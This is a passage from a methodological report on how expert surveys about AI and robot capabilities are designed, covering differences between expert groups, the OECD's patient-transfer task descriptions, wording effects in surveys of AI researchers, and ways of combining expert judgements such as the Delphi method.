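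Having each person rate 13 tasks gives a better picture of those four roboticists, but no more information about other roboticists. If experts' personal averages typically vary by ten points, a study would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points between the groups.

The experts also judged the smaller steps within each task. Roboticists were often slightly more positive, and were confident that machines could handle much of the physical work in metalworking and product design. But both groups doubted that machines could do the physical part of nursing, so the OECD's result for the patient transfer would probably have been similar with more roboticists on the panel.

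### Sector and forecasting record

The monthly LEAP surveys compare people by profession. The second took place in August and September 2025, with 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between these four groups across the first three surveys.

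Individuals within the groups disagreed far more than the groups did. One question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the different professions gave similar forecasts, but the middle half of the experts' answers for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%. (In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*) Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

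These results suggest that changing the balance of professions would rarely alter a LEAP median much. They don't rule out moderate differences between professions, since a percentage based on 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points. The background data that LEAP supplies with each question may also make the professions' answers more similar than in an ordinary survey.

Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments but are usually not AI specialists. The table draws on three LEAP surveys published by the Forecasting Research Institute. The figures on data centres and tiny companies come from late 2025 and appear in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Those on software tasks and overall effects come from results for April and May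 2026. The harm forecast, from May and June, is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
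| Capacity of the largest data centres in 2030, in gigawatts | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

All the figures except the shares in the third row are medians. On the first three questions, the gap between the public and the experts is much larger than the differences between professions suggested by *Introducing LEAP*. The public expected AI to master long software tasks later than the experts did, but expected tiny, very valuable companies slightly sooner. Counting interested members of the public as experts could therefore badly distort a survey's results.

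The gap between experts and superforecasters is less stable. After the late-2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute observed that when the two groups disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for eight-hour software tasks. They also gave a slightly earlier median date for artificial general intelligence (2047 against 2050), which LEAP defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as their labour. That three-year difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century.

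LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show whether a gap between groups lasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap shrank by about half in nine months. The panel also answered robotics questions before April 2026. A breakdown of those answers by specialism would be more relevant to the patient transfer than any of the forecasts above.

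### Explaining a gap

Groups may answer differently because they have different knowledge, because they read the question differently, or because one group's respondents are less representative of that group. Organisers need to know which reason applies, because surveying more roboticists would help if roboticists know something useful, but a misread question needs to be rewritten.

If roboticists know about machines that other experts have missed, the gap between the two groups' ratings should be largest on physical tasks and should shrink once everyone has seen the same evidence. To test this, the organisers could record each expert's rating of the patient transfer, show everyone films and test results from the best existing lifting robots, and ask again. The OECD's data do not show whether roboticists had such knowledge. Kalamova suggests that their confidence about metalworking and product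 design may reflect a more optimistic outlook in general, but they may also have known more about industrial robots. The Japanese housework results suggest that knowledge of how people do the task can matter too.

Organisers can test whether groups interpret a question differently by randomly assigning different wordings within each group. If roboticists picture a purpose-built lifting device and others picture a humanoid nurse, specifying the machine should bring their answers together. Asking people what they imagined is easier and would catch many misunderstandings. The 2016 job estimates are a partial check on whether vague wording caused the gap between Asia and North America. If it were the main cause, the gap should have nearly disappeared for specific jobs. It did for truck drivers, but the North American estimate for retail sales work was still twice as long as the Asian one.

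Even experienced organisers can misinterpret their respondents' answers. One LEAP question asked panel members to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the first report presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the error. A forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that the slowest scenario assumed faster progress in household robots than an optimistic Wall Street analyst expected. Panel members might have given more cautious forecasts if they could have described slower progress. The lack of a slower option could create a gap between professions if some read the scenarios more literally than others.

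Without data on the people who didn't answer a survey, it is hard to tell how much the results depend on who did. Walsh's non-experts expected faster change than the specialists. On average they chose 36.5 of the 70 occupations as at risk of automation, and their median date for human-level machines was 2039. In LEAP, the public usually expects slower change than the experts. Opinion may have shifted between 2017 and 2026, but recruitment may also matter, because Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI beating poker champions who chose to follow a link to the survey. Asking self-selected readers like these and a sample of the public the same question in the same month would show how much recruitment matters.

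Surveys could best explain the gap between Asia and North America by recording where each person works as well as where they were educated. If Chinese-educated researchers in California answered like their American-educated colleagues, and those in Beijing did not, the cause would more likely be their work surroundings than their early training. But people who emigrate may have held different views before they left, so organisers would also need to survey the same researchers before and after they moved.

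The same problem affects comparisons by how much people have thought about AI. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or a similar loss of control was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may make people more concerned, or concerned people may think about it more. Surveying the same people every year and recording what they had read in between could show which came first.

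## How must a task be described so that experts judge the same thing?

Every task description leaves something out, and experts fill the gaps with their own assumptions. If one expert pictures a light patient in a quiet laboratory and another pictures a heavy patient on a busy ward, their ratings may differ even though they have the same opinion of today's robots. Adding more experts doesn't help, because the new ones have to guess too. The OECD encountered this problem in its two studies of occupational tasks in 2022.

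### Twelve experts and 13 tasks

The patient transfer was one of 13 tasks in the first study, in July 2022. Kalamova reports that the tasks came from nine German and American tests for six occupations: nursing, cosmetology, metalworking, product design, office work and dental assistance. The 12 experts had a week to rate the tasks online, using the 0% to 100% confidence scale, on which 50% meant "Maybe". The OECD then averaged the answers for each task, excluding "Don't know" answers.

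The averages ranged from 10% to 92%. Experts were far more confident about the dental assistants' tasks than about tasks that required precise hand movements or advanced reasoning. Kalamova finds this unsurprising, since computers were already better than people at retrieving information.

A second question divided each task into steps and asked which ones AI could do independently. Most experts thought AI could find specialist terms, use correct grammar in office documents and choose the right materials for a cosmetic treatment. Fewer than five of the 12 thought it could communicate with patients, place rods in a customer's hair or smooth the rough edges of a metal part. The experts liked this breakdown, but it can give a different impression from the overall rating. They generally thought a machine could handle the physical side of a manicure, yet their average confidence that it could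 do the whole manicure was only 35%.

The ratings predate ChatGPT, so those for language and reasoning are now only of historical interest, but the problems the experts had with the questions are still relevant.

### Eighteen capabilities on three levels

Many experts said they had to guess at the circumstances of the work. One task was to create a three-dimensional model with design software, but the description did not specify whether the object was a cup or a car. In September 2022 the OECD tried asking experts about the abilities each task requires, hoping they could then ignore the details of the workplace.

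It borrowed a list of 18 capabilities from a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey, including sensory perception, creativity, gross motor skills (large movements of the body) and social and emotional sensing. The OECD kept nine of the 13 tasks, added videos and fuller job analyses, and chose the few capabilities most relevant to each. Experts then used three levels, from basic to human-like, to rate how good AI currently was at each capability and how good a human had to be.

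An expert's score for a task was the share of its capabilities on which AI equalled or exceeded the human requirement. If an expert rates five capabilities for the patient transfer, and AI meets the requirement on all of them except gross motor skills, the score is 80%, even though the machine may drop the patient. Kalamova acknowledges that this method treats all capabilities as equally important. Results for some tasks were similar to those in July, while others changed in different directions.

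The experts found the levels especially confusing. For fine motor skills, level 1 meant handling simple objects such as large solid ones, level 2 meant handling delicate ones such as an egg, and level 3 meant high human dexterity. Most capabilities had no example as concrete as the egg, and some examples were wrong. The lowest level of social and emotional sensing had the same examples as sensory perception (object detection, light status and temperature), none of which involves sensing a person's mood.

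In the 2022 version, the vagueness had mostly shifted from the task to the rating scale. Some experts did not know whether to rate AI's ability in general or only within the task. Others pointed out that people forgive social clumsiness in a machine more readily than in a human, so ratings of machines and humans used different standards. Many chose "Don't know". The experts recommended a scale with at least five levels, clear thresholds and real examples, and the OECD's later AI Capability Indicators have five levels.

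### What a description has to settle

The table lists nine details that a task description should specify. The examples come from Kalamova's account of the two studies, except the budget example, which comes from Baret and colleagues.

| Detail | Example from the OECD's studies |
|---|---|
| One general system or a special one | Experts asked whether to imagine a humanoid robot that does many jobs or a device built only to assist patients. |
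| Preparation time and budget | In earlier studies experts could assume one year and $1 million of development, which some considered unrealistic. |
| Setting | A robot may work well in a factory but fail in a home, where conditions vary more. |
| Robot hardware | The OECD gave no guidance on which robots to assume, so experts relied on whatever they happened to know. |
| Speed | Experts thought AI could potentially weld metal but might struggle under time pressure. |
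| Safety | Experts worried about machines touching human bodies, though some did not know the latest methods of controlling robots. |
| Error rate | A robot may manage each step of a task but fail overall because errors accumulate. |
| Freedom to redesign the task | Experts could adapt the test materials to suit AI, but some wanted to redesign the whole task around the machine. |
| Human standard | Experts asked whether "better" than a human meant more accurate, faster or something else. |

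A 2018 survey shows how much the first detail can matter. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do 90% of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance within 25 years if many systems could share the work, but within 32.5 years if one broadly capable system had to do it. Respondents saw both questions on the same page, so they knew which kind of system each one meant, whereas the experts in the OECD's study had to guess.

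Error rates matter most in tasks with many steps. If the patient transfer has ten steps and a machine gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). This assumes that errors are independent and that the machine can't recover from them. Two experts who agree about the robot might therefore give different answers, "yes" if they are thinking about single steps and "no" if they are thinking about the whole transfer.

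A description can settle several details in a few words. In their surveys of AI authors, Grace and colleagues asked when a machine would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", which sets the speed and the human standard. Another task was to assemble any LEGO set with "non-specialized robotics hardware". A third was to wire a new house, given a one-sentence instruction and the information a human would get, with no further help. None of the three descriptions gives an acceptable error rate, so it's unclear whether a machine that leaves a dangerous socket in one house in ten has succeeded.

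Surveys also need to define what "can" means. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that asked when similar milestones would be "achieved and made public". A lifting robot that a company could build but hasn't would count under the first definition but not the second. Differences between the two surveys' dates therefore reflect the change of wording as well as any change of opinion.

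### How the OECD changed its instructions

The OECD had been refining its instructions since the 2016 pilot. No ready-made product could take the Survey of Adult Skills, so the experts had to agree on what "current" technology meant. Baret and colleagues report that the experts settled on existing techniques that a team could adapt with one year and $1 million. The experts could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe".

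The OECD kept this instruction in 2021, when the raters of the numeracy questions imagined different systems and gave very different ratings. Their written reasons and the discussion that followed showed that they broadly agreed about what AI could do with such questions, so much of the disagreement in their ratings was about what the OECD was asking them to rate.

For later studies the OECD wrote a document explaining which skill a test measures and how, what makes some questions harder, and how examiners mark the answers. It also supplied sample questions (ten for the PISA science test), which experts could treat as the training data for an imagined system. In the PISA study, experts first had to describe the system they would build, then rate it on every question. This made it clear that one system had to handle all the questions, and it gave the OECD a record of the system each expert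 had in mind.

For the occupational tasks, the OECD dropped the limits on time and money and let experts assume any amount of development work that used established techniques. Some experts had found the earlier figure unrealistic, but without a set figure, each expert could assume a different one. One might allow a small team six months, and another a large company ten years. A shared limit, even an imperfect one, seems better than none, especially since the experts also complained that a specialised system might cost too much to be worth building.

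Baret and colleagues found that the new instructions improved understanding, but experts still needed a discussion to clear up the remaining confusion. They also warn that people will read only a limited amount of preparatory material when the rating takes hours. Organisers should therefore focus on the details most likely to change the answer.

### Do short descriptions make tasks look easier?

The 13 descriptions varied in length, partly because the OECD wanted to see whether length affected the ratings. Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings. In the clearest comparison, between two cosmetology tasks, the manicure had a short description and averaged 35%, while chemical waving had a detailed one and averaged 19%. If all 12 experts rated both, the 16-point gap is equivalent to about eight of them choosing one step higher on the scale for the manicure.

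Kalamova offers two explanations. A short description may hide difficulties, such as the weight of an object or how different types of hair react to a chemical. Or the manicure may be easier for a machine, because it requires less dexterity and carries less risk than applying chemicals to someone's head. The data can't separate these explanations, because the OECD never tested the same task with both a short and a long description. The experts' greater optimism about the physical steps of the manicure doesn't help either, because they had read the same short description before judging those steps.

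The September study doesn't properly test this. It provided more information about each task, but it also changed the question and the scale, and dropped the tasks with limited descriptions.

The OECD could run a better test without extra experts. It could write a short and a long version of all 13 tasks, give six experts the short version of about half of them and the long version of the rest, and do the reverse for the other six. That would produce 78 ratings of each version, covering the same tasks. If the short versions still scored higher, the descriptions would be the likely cause.

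### What does 50% mean?

The OECD's confidence scale uses one question to capture both how capable the machine is and how sure the expert is. Baret and colleagues report that the computer scientists and psychologists who advised the OECD in March 2021 supported this approach. One question takes less time than two, and experts could explain their answers in comments. But an answer in the middle of the scale can mean several things.

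Suppose three experts choose 50% for the patient transfer. The first knows little about lifting robots. The second knows one prototype well and has seen it succeed with light dummies and fail with heavy ones. The third is certain that a machine can do the lifting but not the conversation. Only the first is unsure, and could just as well have chosen "Don't know", which the OECD would have left out of the average. A health ministry would want to find a better-informed expert in the first case, set a weight limit in the second and keep a nurse in the room in the third.

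This is less of a problem when a task has a clear pass mark. A PISA question has a correct answer, so 50% can reasonably mean an even chance that the system would get it right. The patient transfer had no stated pass mark for machines, so an expert who is certain that a robot would succeed six times out of ten cannot tell whether that counts as being able to do the task. If the robot had to succeed 99 times out of 100, that expert should answer 0%.

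Organisers can separate capability from confidence by asking experts for a success rate and a range around it. For example, two experts may both estimate that a machine would succeed 50 times out of 100, but one is certain the figure is between 45 and 55, while the other thinks it could be anywhere from 5 to 95.

### Wording experiments in the surveys of AI authors

The OECD's studies suggest that wording matters but, unlike the surveys of published AI researchers, they never randomly assigned experts to different wordings. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and asked a smaller group when machines would do so in every occupation. Within each group, a random half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this happening to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within given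 numbers of years.

The table shows median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The first column of figures comes from people asked for years, and the other two from people asked for probabilities.

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
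| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% | 95% |

The question about every task used 40 years instead of 50 because of a typing error. The organisers kept the error in later surveys so that the results would remain comparable.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks added 50 years to the median date. Among respondents who gave probabilities, it reduced the chance within 20 years by a factor of a thousand. The dates that Grace and colleagues published come from averaged curves instead of medians, and they show an even larger gap. In 2016 the forecast was 45 years for every task and 122 for every occupation, a gap of 77 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it persisted even though the forecasts themselves changed a lot.

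Experts also gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities instead of years. Those asked for years gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 40 years, while those asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance over the same period. The gap was widest for distant events. Both groups gave truck driving an even chance of being automated within ten years, but for AI research, those asked for years gave an even chance within 50 years and those asked for probabilities gave 10%. After allowing for region, gender, seniority and citations, Grace and colleagues found that asking for years shortened the forecast for every task by about 29%. The gap was larger in the 2023 survey, at 17 years against 34.

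### Incoherent beliefs or different questions?

If machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation. The predicted date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but the surveys consistently find that it is later. Because different people answered the two questions, this doesn't show that any individual held contradictory beliefs. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap.

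Part of it may come from differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came last in a series, after respondents had given dates for the four jobs in the table and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. In 2023 they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just named a job that seems especially hard to automate is likely to remember it when asked about every occupation.

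Respondents may also see an occupation as more than a collection of tasks. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, warns readers not to compare the date for "math research", a narrow task in the survey, with the date for the occupation of AI researcher. A machine that proves publishable theorems would not necessarily do everything a mathematician does. A less convincing explanation, from RAND's report, is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 2023 definitions of both milestones included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation requires respondents to have ignored it.

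How strictly people interpret "every" could explain much of the gap between forecasts for every task and every occupation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that raising the share of paid tasks from 90% to 99% doubled the median time to a 50% chance, from 25 years to 50. If respondents read "every task" as "nearly every task", but took "every occupation" literally because they had just named a very difficult one, a gap of several decades would be unsurprising. Nobody has tested this directly, but a survey could do so by asking some people about every task after the series of jobs, and others about every occupation without that series.

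There is also some evidence that the answers were inconsistent. In 2016, the people who answered the whole series gave a median of 100 years until the job they expected to be among the last could be automated, but 90 years until all occupations could be, even though the second cannot happen before the first. The difference is small and could be due to chance, since fewer than 100 people answered.

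The gap between years and probabilities is harder to explain, because the two forms ask about the same event, and anyone with a settled view of how its probability rises over time should answer both consistently. The most likely explanation is that many researchers have no such view and work out an answer from whatever information is in the question. Asking for a year may also suggest that the event will happen, whereas someone who doubts it can answer a question about probability with 1%. In the 2018 survey, 15 of the 164 people who finished gave at least one date so distant that Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated it as "never".

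Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether fixed-date or fixed-probability questions are more accurate, so they average the two. This is a reasonable compromise, but the published date then partly depends on how many people receive each form. Researchers still use both. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave some AI researchers fixed dates and others fixed probabilities when asking them to guess what other people believe about machine experience. Organisers could show respondents what their answers imply in the other form and let them revise. A simpler check is to ask respondents what they thought the question meant, as AI Impacts (2022) did with an optional comment box.

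Questions about what existing machines can do don't involve future dates, but they can still be unclear about whether a machine must handle every case. Whether a robot can move "a patient" depends on whether that means a typical patient or any patient who might be in the bed.

### The patient transfer, badly and well

A poor version of the question would be:

> How confident are you that AI can move a patient from a bed to a wheelchair?

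Two experts could both be right if one answers 100%, thinking of a motorised hoist with a nurse at the controls, and the other answers 0%, thinking of a humanoid robot working alone.

A better version is below. Its figures are only illustrations, and nurses should help to choose the real ones.

> The patient is an adult weighing 50 to 100 kilograms whose right side is paralysed after a stroke. The patient is awake, understands simple instructions and can put weight on the left leg. The machine must move the patient from a hospital bed to a wheelchair and back, on an ordinary ward where it has not worked before. You may choose any robot or lifting device that exists today, even if it is only a laboratory prototype or was built only for this job. A team has one year and $2 million to adapt it with established techniques. The team may change the bed, the wheelchair or the order of the steps.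 A nurse may watch and press a stop button, but may not operate the machine or touch the patient. An attempt succeeds if the machine checks who the patient is, explains each movement, follows hygiene rules, keeps the patient's body aligned, takes at most ten minutes in each direction and causes no fall or injury. Assume that a newly qualified nurse succeeds in 99 of 100 attempts. In 100 attempts with different patients, how many times would the best machine succeed? Give your best estimate, and a range that you are 90% sure contains the true number. Name the machine or research behind your answer, and list anything you had to assume.

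Answers to this version apply only to this kind of patient on this kind of ward. To learn about patient transfers in general, the organisers would need several versions, perhaps with a heavier patient, a confused one and a small bedroom at home. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used this approach on a much larger scale, with a survey pool of 69,216 specific examples of 11,536 tasks from an American database of occupations, an average of six per task. Only people with relevant work experience could evaluate them. Rating six versions of the patient transfer would take each expert longer, but the organisers could then tell whether a low rating was due to the lifting, the conversation or the size of the room.

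## Should experts answer alone or discuss first?

Experts know different things about machines, even when organisers describe the patient transfer carefully. If one of 12 experts has watched a lifting robot at work, the others can learn about it by talking before they answer, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or confident. The safest order is usually to answer alone, discuss, and then answer alone again, with the organisers keeping both sets of answers.

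### Five procedures

Baret and colleagues describe two ways to turn several opinions into a group judgement. Experts can reach one through discussion (behavioural aggregation), or the organisers can calculate one from separate answers (mathematical aggregation). Most procedures combine the two.

A one-off survey combines experts' answers purely by calculation. The organisers send everyone the same questions and usually average the answers, counting each person equally. The experts don't communicate, so nobody can dominate. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of experts grows, but a misunderstanding that many of them share does not. And if only one expert has seen a lifting robot, that expert can't tell the others about it.

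In the Delphi method, experts first answer anonymously, often giving reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, and each expert can then anonymously revise their own. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle. Experts can learn about the robot from each other's written reasons, and a famous professor's opinion looks like anyone else's. However, the summary also puts pressure on experts to agree with the majority. An expert who sees that most people chose 25% may switch to that answer without having learned anything about robots.

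In the nominal group technique, experts meet in a room, write down private estimates, discuss them, and then privately write new estimates, which the organisers average. Discussion conveys more detail than a written summary because experts can ask questions, such as which robot was used and how heavy the patient was. Because the second estimates are private, experts can disagree without saying so aloud. Status can still influence them, since everyone has heard who argued for what.

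The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) follows a similar order. Experts look into the question and make private estimates, then meet a facilitator, usually online, mainly to make sure they all understand the task the same way. They then estimate again in private. They also answer test questions with known answers, and the organisers give more weight to the estimates of those who do well. This guards against giving poorly informed and well-informed answers equal weight, but the discussion can still sway people.

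In a facilitated group meeting, such as the Sheffield method, experts talk until they agree on one answer. The facilitator has to draw in quiet members, withhold their own opinions and stop the group from settling too early. In a well-run meeting, experts can defer to whoever knows the subject best, such as the roboticist on lifting or the language specialists on conversation. Baret and colleagues warn that a badly run meeting can lead to overconfidence, group polarisation (the group moves further in the direction it already leaned) and groupthink (members keep their doubts to themselves to preserve harmony). A single agreed answer also leaves no record of who doubted it.

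The choice depends partly on how many experts and questions there are. Thousands of survey respondents can't hold a discussion, and organisers with many questions have to rely more on calculation to combine the answers because discussion is slow.

### From a two-day meeting to an online survey

In its studies of education tests, the OECD gradually moved from having experts discuss their answers towards having them answer separately. In May 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days to rate whether AI could answer questions from the Survey of Adult Skills. They had received the questions in advance, and they gave and debated their ratings at the meeting. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* concluded from this exercise that only 13% of workers used these skills daily at a level clearly above that of computers.

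Baret and colleagues say the meeting was useful for working out what the experts should rate, but it was expensive and left little time for individual thought. In *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the OECD (2023) adds that discussions of a particular technique often consisted only of naming a relevant research article.

In December 2021 the OECD used what it calls a modified Delphi method. Eleven experts, six of them from the 2016 group, received the questions a week early and had two weeks to rate all 113 online (57 on literacy and 56 on numeracy). They could email the whole group while they worked, and several did, so their first answers were not completely independent. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each had a handout showing their own rating of every question beside the group average, and they focused on the questions they had disagreed on. Afterwards they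 could reopen the survey and revise their answers.

Because the experts disagreed so strongly about numeracy, the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning in September 2022. These specialists rated only the numeracy questions, with clearer instructions, and then held their own online meeting.

The table shows the share of questions that a majority of experts thought AI could answer. The last column is the standard deviation of the experts' personal averages, in percentage points, from the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023). For literacy, the report gives only a range, which also covers the science study described below.

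| Test and year | Experts | When they talked | Questions AI could answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, 2016 | 11 | While rating | 55% | 14.5 to 17.3 |
| Literacy, 2021 | 11 | Mostly afterwards | 80% | 14.5 to 17.3 |
| Numeracy, 2016 | 11 | While rating | About 80% | 22.3 |
| Numeracy, 2021 | 11 | Mostly afterwards | 66% (with the 2022 group) | 35.1 |
| Numeracy, 2022 | 4 | Afterwards | 66% (with the 2021 group) | 24.0 |

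The rise in literacy matches the progress of language models over those years. The fall in numeracy is implausible, since AI had not become worse at arithmetic. The 2021 spread is very wide. For comparison, the standard deviation would have been about 50 if half the experts had said 0% to everything and the other half 100%.

On an average numeracy question, 74% of the experts who gave a definite answer were on the majority side in 2016, when they talked while rating, but only 62% were in 2021 and 2022. It seems more likely that talking early helped the 2016 experts settle on one reading of the more varied numeracy questions than that meeting in person simply made them conform. Conformity should have raised agreement about literacy too, but the average majority there was 75% in 2016 and 78% in 2021.

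Another explanation, from the OECD, is that little research on mathematical reasoning existed in 2016, and people may find it easier to agree when there is less to know. The 2016 experts were also less sure. About half of the numeracy questions received at least three answers of "Maybe" or "Don't know" that year, compared with 18% in the later study, even though the later study had more raters. The two studies also differed in their members and rating scales, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of discussion.

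### Why experts changed their minds but not their answers

None of the 11 experts revised any ratings after the 2021 meeting, although Baret and colleagues report that experts in these meetings often said how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better. They suggest that the conversation had already let experts explain and reconsider their views. Busy researchers also had little reason to spend time going back through a long survey. The OECD didn't press them to revise their ratings, and it dropped the option from later studies.

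The published ratings are therefore the experts' first answers, in effect a one-off survey that the OECD followed with a discussion. The meeting could not have pushed the experts towards agreement in these ratings, but the ratings still contain every misunderstanding that the meeting cleared up.

One test question gives a salesperson's travel log and asks how much the company owes for the latest trip, which means multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts rated AI highly because a team could train a system on similar tables. Others gave low ratings because they doubted that the same system could also handle the maps, graphs and pictures elsewhere in the test. Each group could accept the other's point about the technology and still give opposite ratings, so the ratings alone didn't show whether they disagreed about it.

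How one expert interprets the task can change the group's result. Vasile Rus of the University of Memphis gave AI an average rating of 70% on numeracy in 2016 and 2% in 2021. He explained that he had imagined a much more general system in 2021. Among the six people who took part both times, the mean rating rose from 58% to 67%. Without Rus, it would have risen from 56% to 80%.

The OECD had told experts to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, so those who pictured a different system for each type of question had strayed further from the instructions than Rus. He should not necessarily have raised his rating. If the others had revised their answers instead, the numeracy result might have fallen even lower. Without a second round, nobody can say what the group thought once it had agreed on the question.

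The four specialists in 2022 all understood that one system had to do everything, and all thought AI could not yet pass the test but soon would. But they differed on whether to count preparation time. Three gave middling to high ratings because the instructions allowed time to adapt existing techniques, and they expected a team to succeed in less than a year. The fourth rated AI as it was that day and gave very low ratings. The OECD concluded that it should shorten the period allowed for preparation.

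The OECD had no second round, so it reported what experts had said in the meetings alongside their ratings. This is useful, but it relies on staff members' account of the conversation, and experts who stay silent can appear to agree. It would be easier and more reliable to hold an anonymous vote on the ten questions with the widest disagreement before the meeting ends. That would take a few minutes and provide a second set of numbers to compare with the first.

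### Core experts and newcomers

In 2022 the OECD compared how two groups rated 20 published science questions from PISA. Twelve core experts, who had worked with the project before, saw the questions in advance, rated them online and then met to discuss the results. The other group, 33 people from the recruitment experiment, had a month to complete the survey and no contact with one another.

The table gives each group's average confidence that AI could answer the questions, taken from the OECD's comparison.

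| Difficulty | 12 core experts | 33 new experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% | 5 |
| Medium | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Hard | 56% | 45% | 11 |

Both groups were less confident about harder questions, and the spread of opinion was similar in each. The OECD took this as support for small panels and decided to rely on groups of familiar experts from then on.

The science study provides almost no evidence about how discussion affects ratings, because the core experts also rated individually, in an online survey before their meeting, and didn't revise their ratings afterwards. Both columns therefore contain individual answers. The study does suggest that a dozen people who know the project give roughly the same answers as 33 newcomers.

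The core experts were more confident at every level of difficulty, and the gap grew as the questions became harder. They may have known more about recent systems, or earlier meetings may have given them a shared outlook. The newcomers also used a continuous scale, while the core group chose from fixed steps. The OECD could have removed most of these doubts by splitting the 33 newcomers at random, letting half of them discuss the questions, and asking everyone to rate the questions again.

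### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger Delphi study in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 272 experts from many countries about 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. The questions were about harm rather than what machines can do, so the results matter here only as evidence about the method.

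In each of the study's three rounds, experts gave ratings and reasons, saw other people's responses and could update their earlier ratings. They judged how severe each risk in their area of expertise would be over five years, dividing their probability among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was most vulnerable and who should act. The team collected the answers anonymously and later named many participants as co-authors, one of the incentives the OECD had tested.

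Saeri and colleagues wanted the feedback to reveal real disagreements and remove those caused by people misunderstanding a definition. A meeting could not have done this for 272 people in a few hours, since each would have had less than a minute to speak.

The rounds did not fix a question that was poorly suited to one of the 24 risks. That risk concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the harm categories on the severity scale applied to AI systems. The team told experts to adapt the category for human and civil rights. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, not a view of the risk. When rating responsibility, some considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to people. The team left these ratings out of its main charts. Without the written reasons, it might have published them as real disagreement.

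The team also deliberately left the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario vague, describing it in a single sentence because it feared that a specific budget would influence the answers. It acknowledges that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. Seeing another expert's rating helps little if neither knows which policies the other had in mind.

After three rounds of feedback, the panel still disagreed about which risks mattered most. When the team asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if people had picked at random. This disagreement doesn't rule out conformity on individual ratings. We can't tell from an average, such as the panel's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, whether people reached it by learning something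 or by following the group.

### Telling learning from conformity

The 12 invented experts from earlier rated the patient transfer at 0% (four people), 25% (five), 50% (one) and 75% (two). If the two at 75% move down to 25% after seeing the results, the average falls from 27% to 19% and the spread narrows, but the ratings alone don't show whether the new average is better. It is better if the two had been picturing a hoist with a nurse at the controls and have now corrected that misunderstanding. If they had seen a robot do the job and lost confidence because others disagreed, the group has lost its best evidence.

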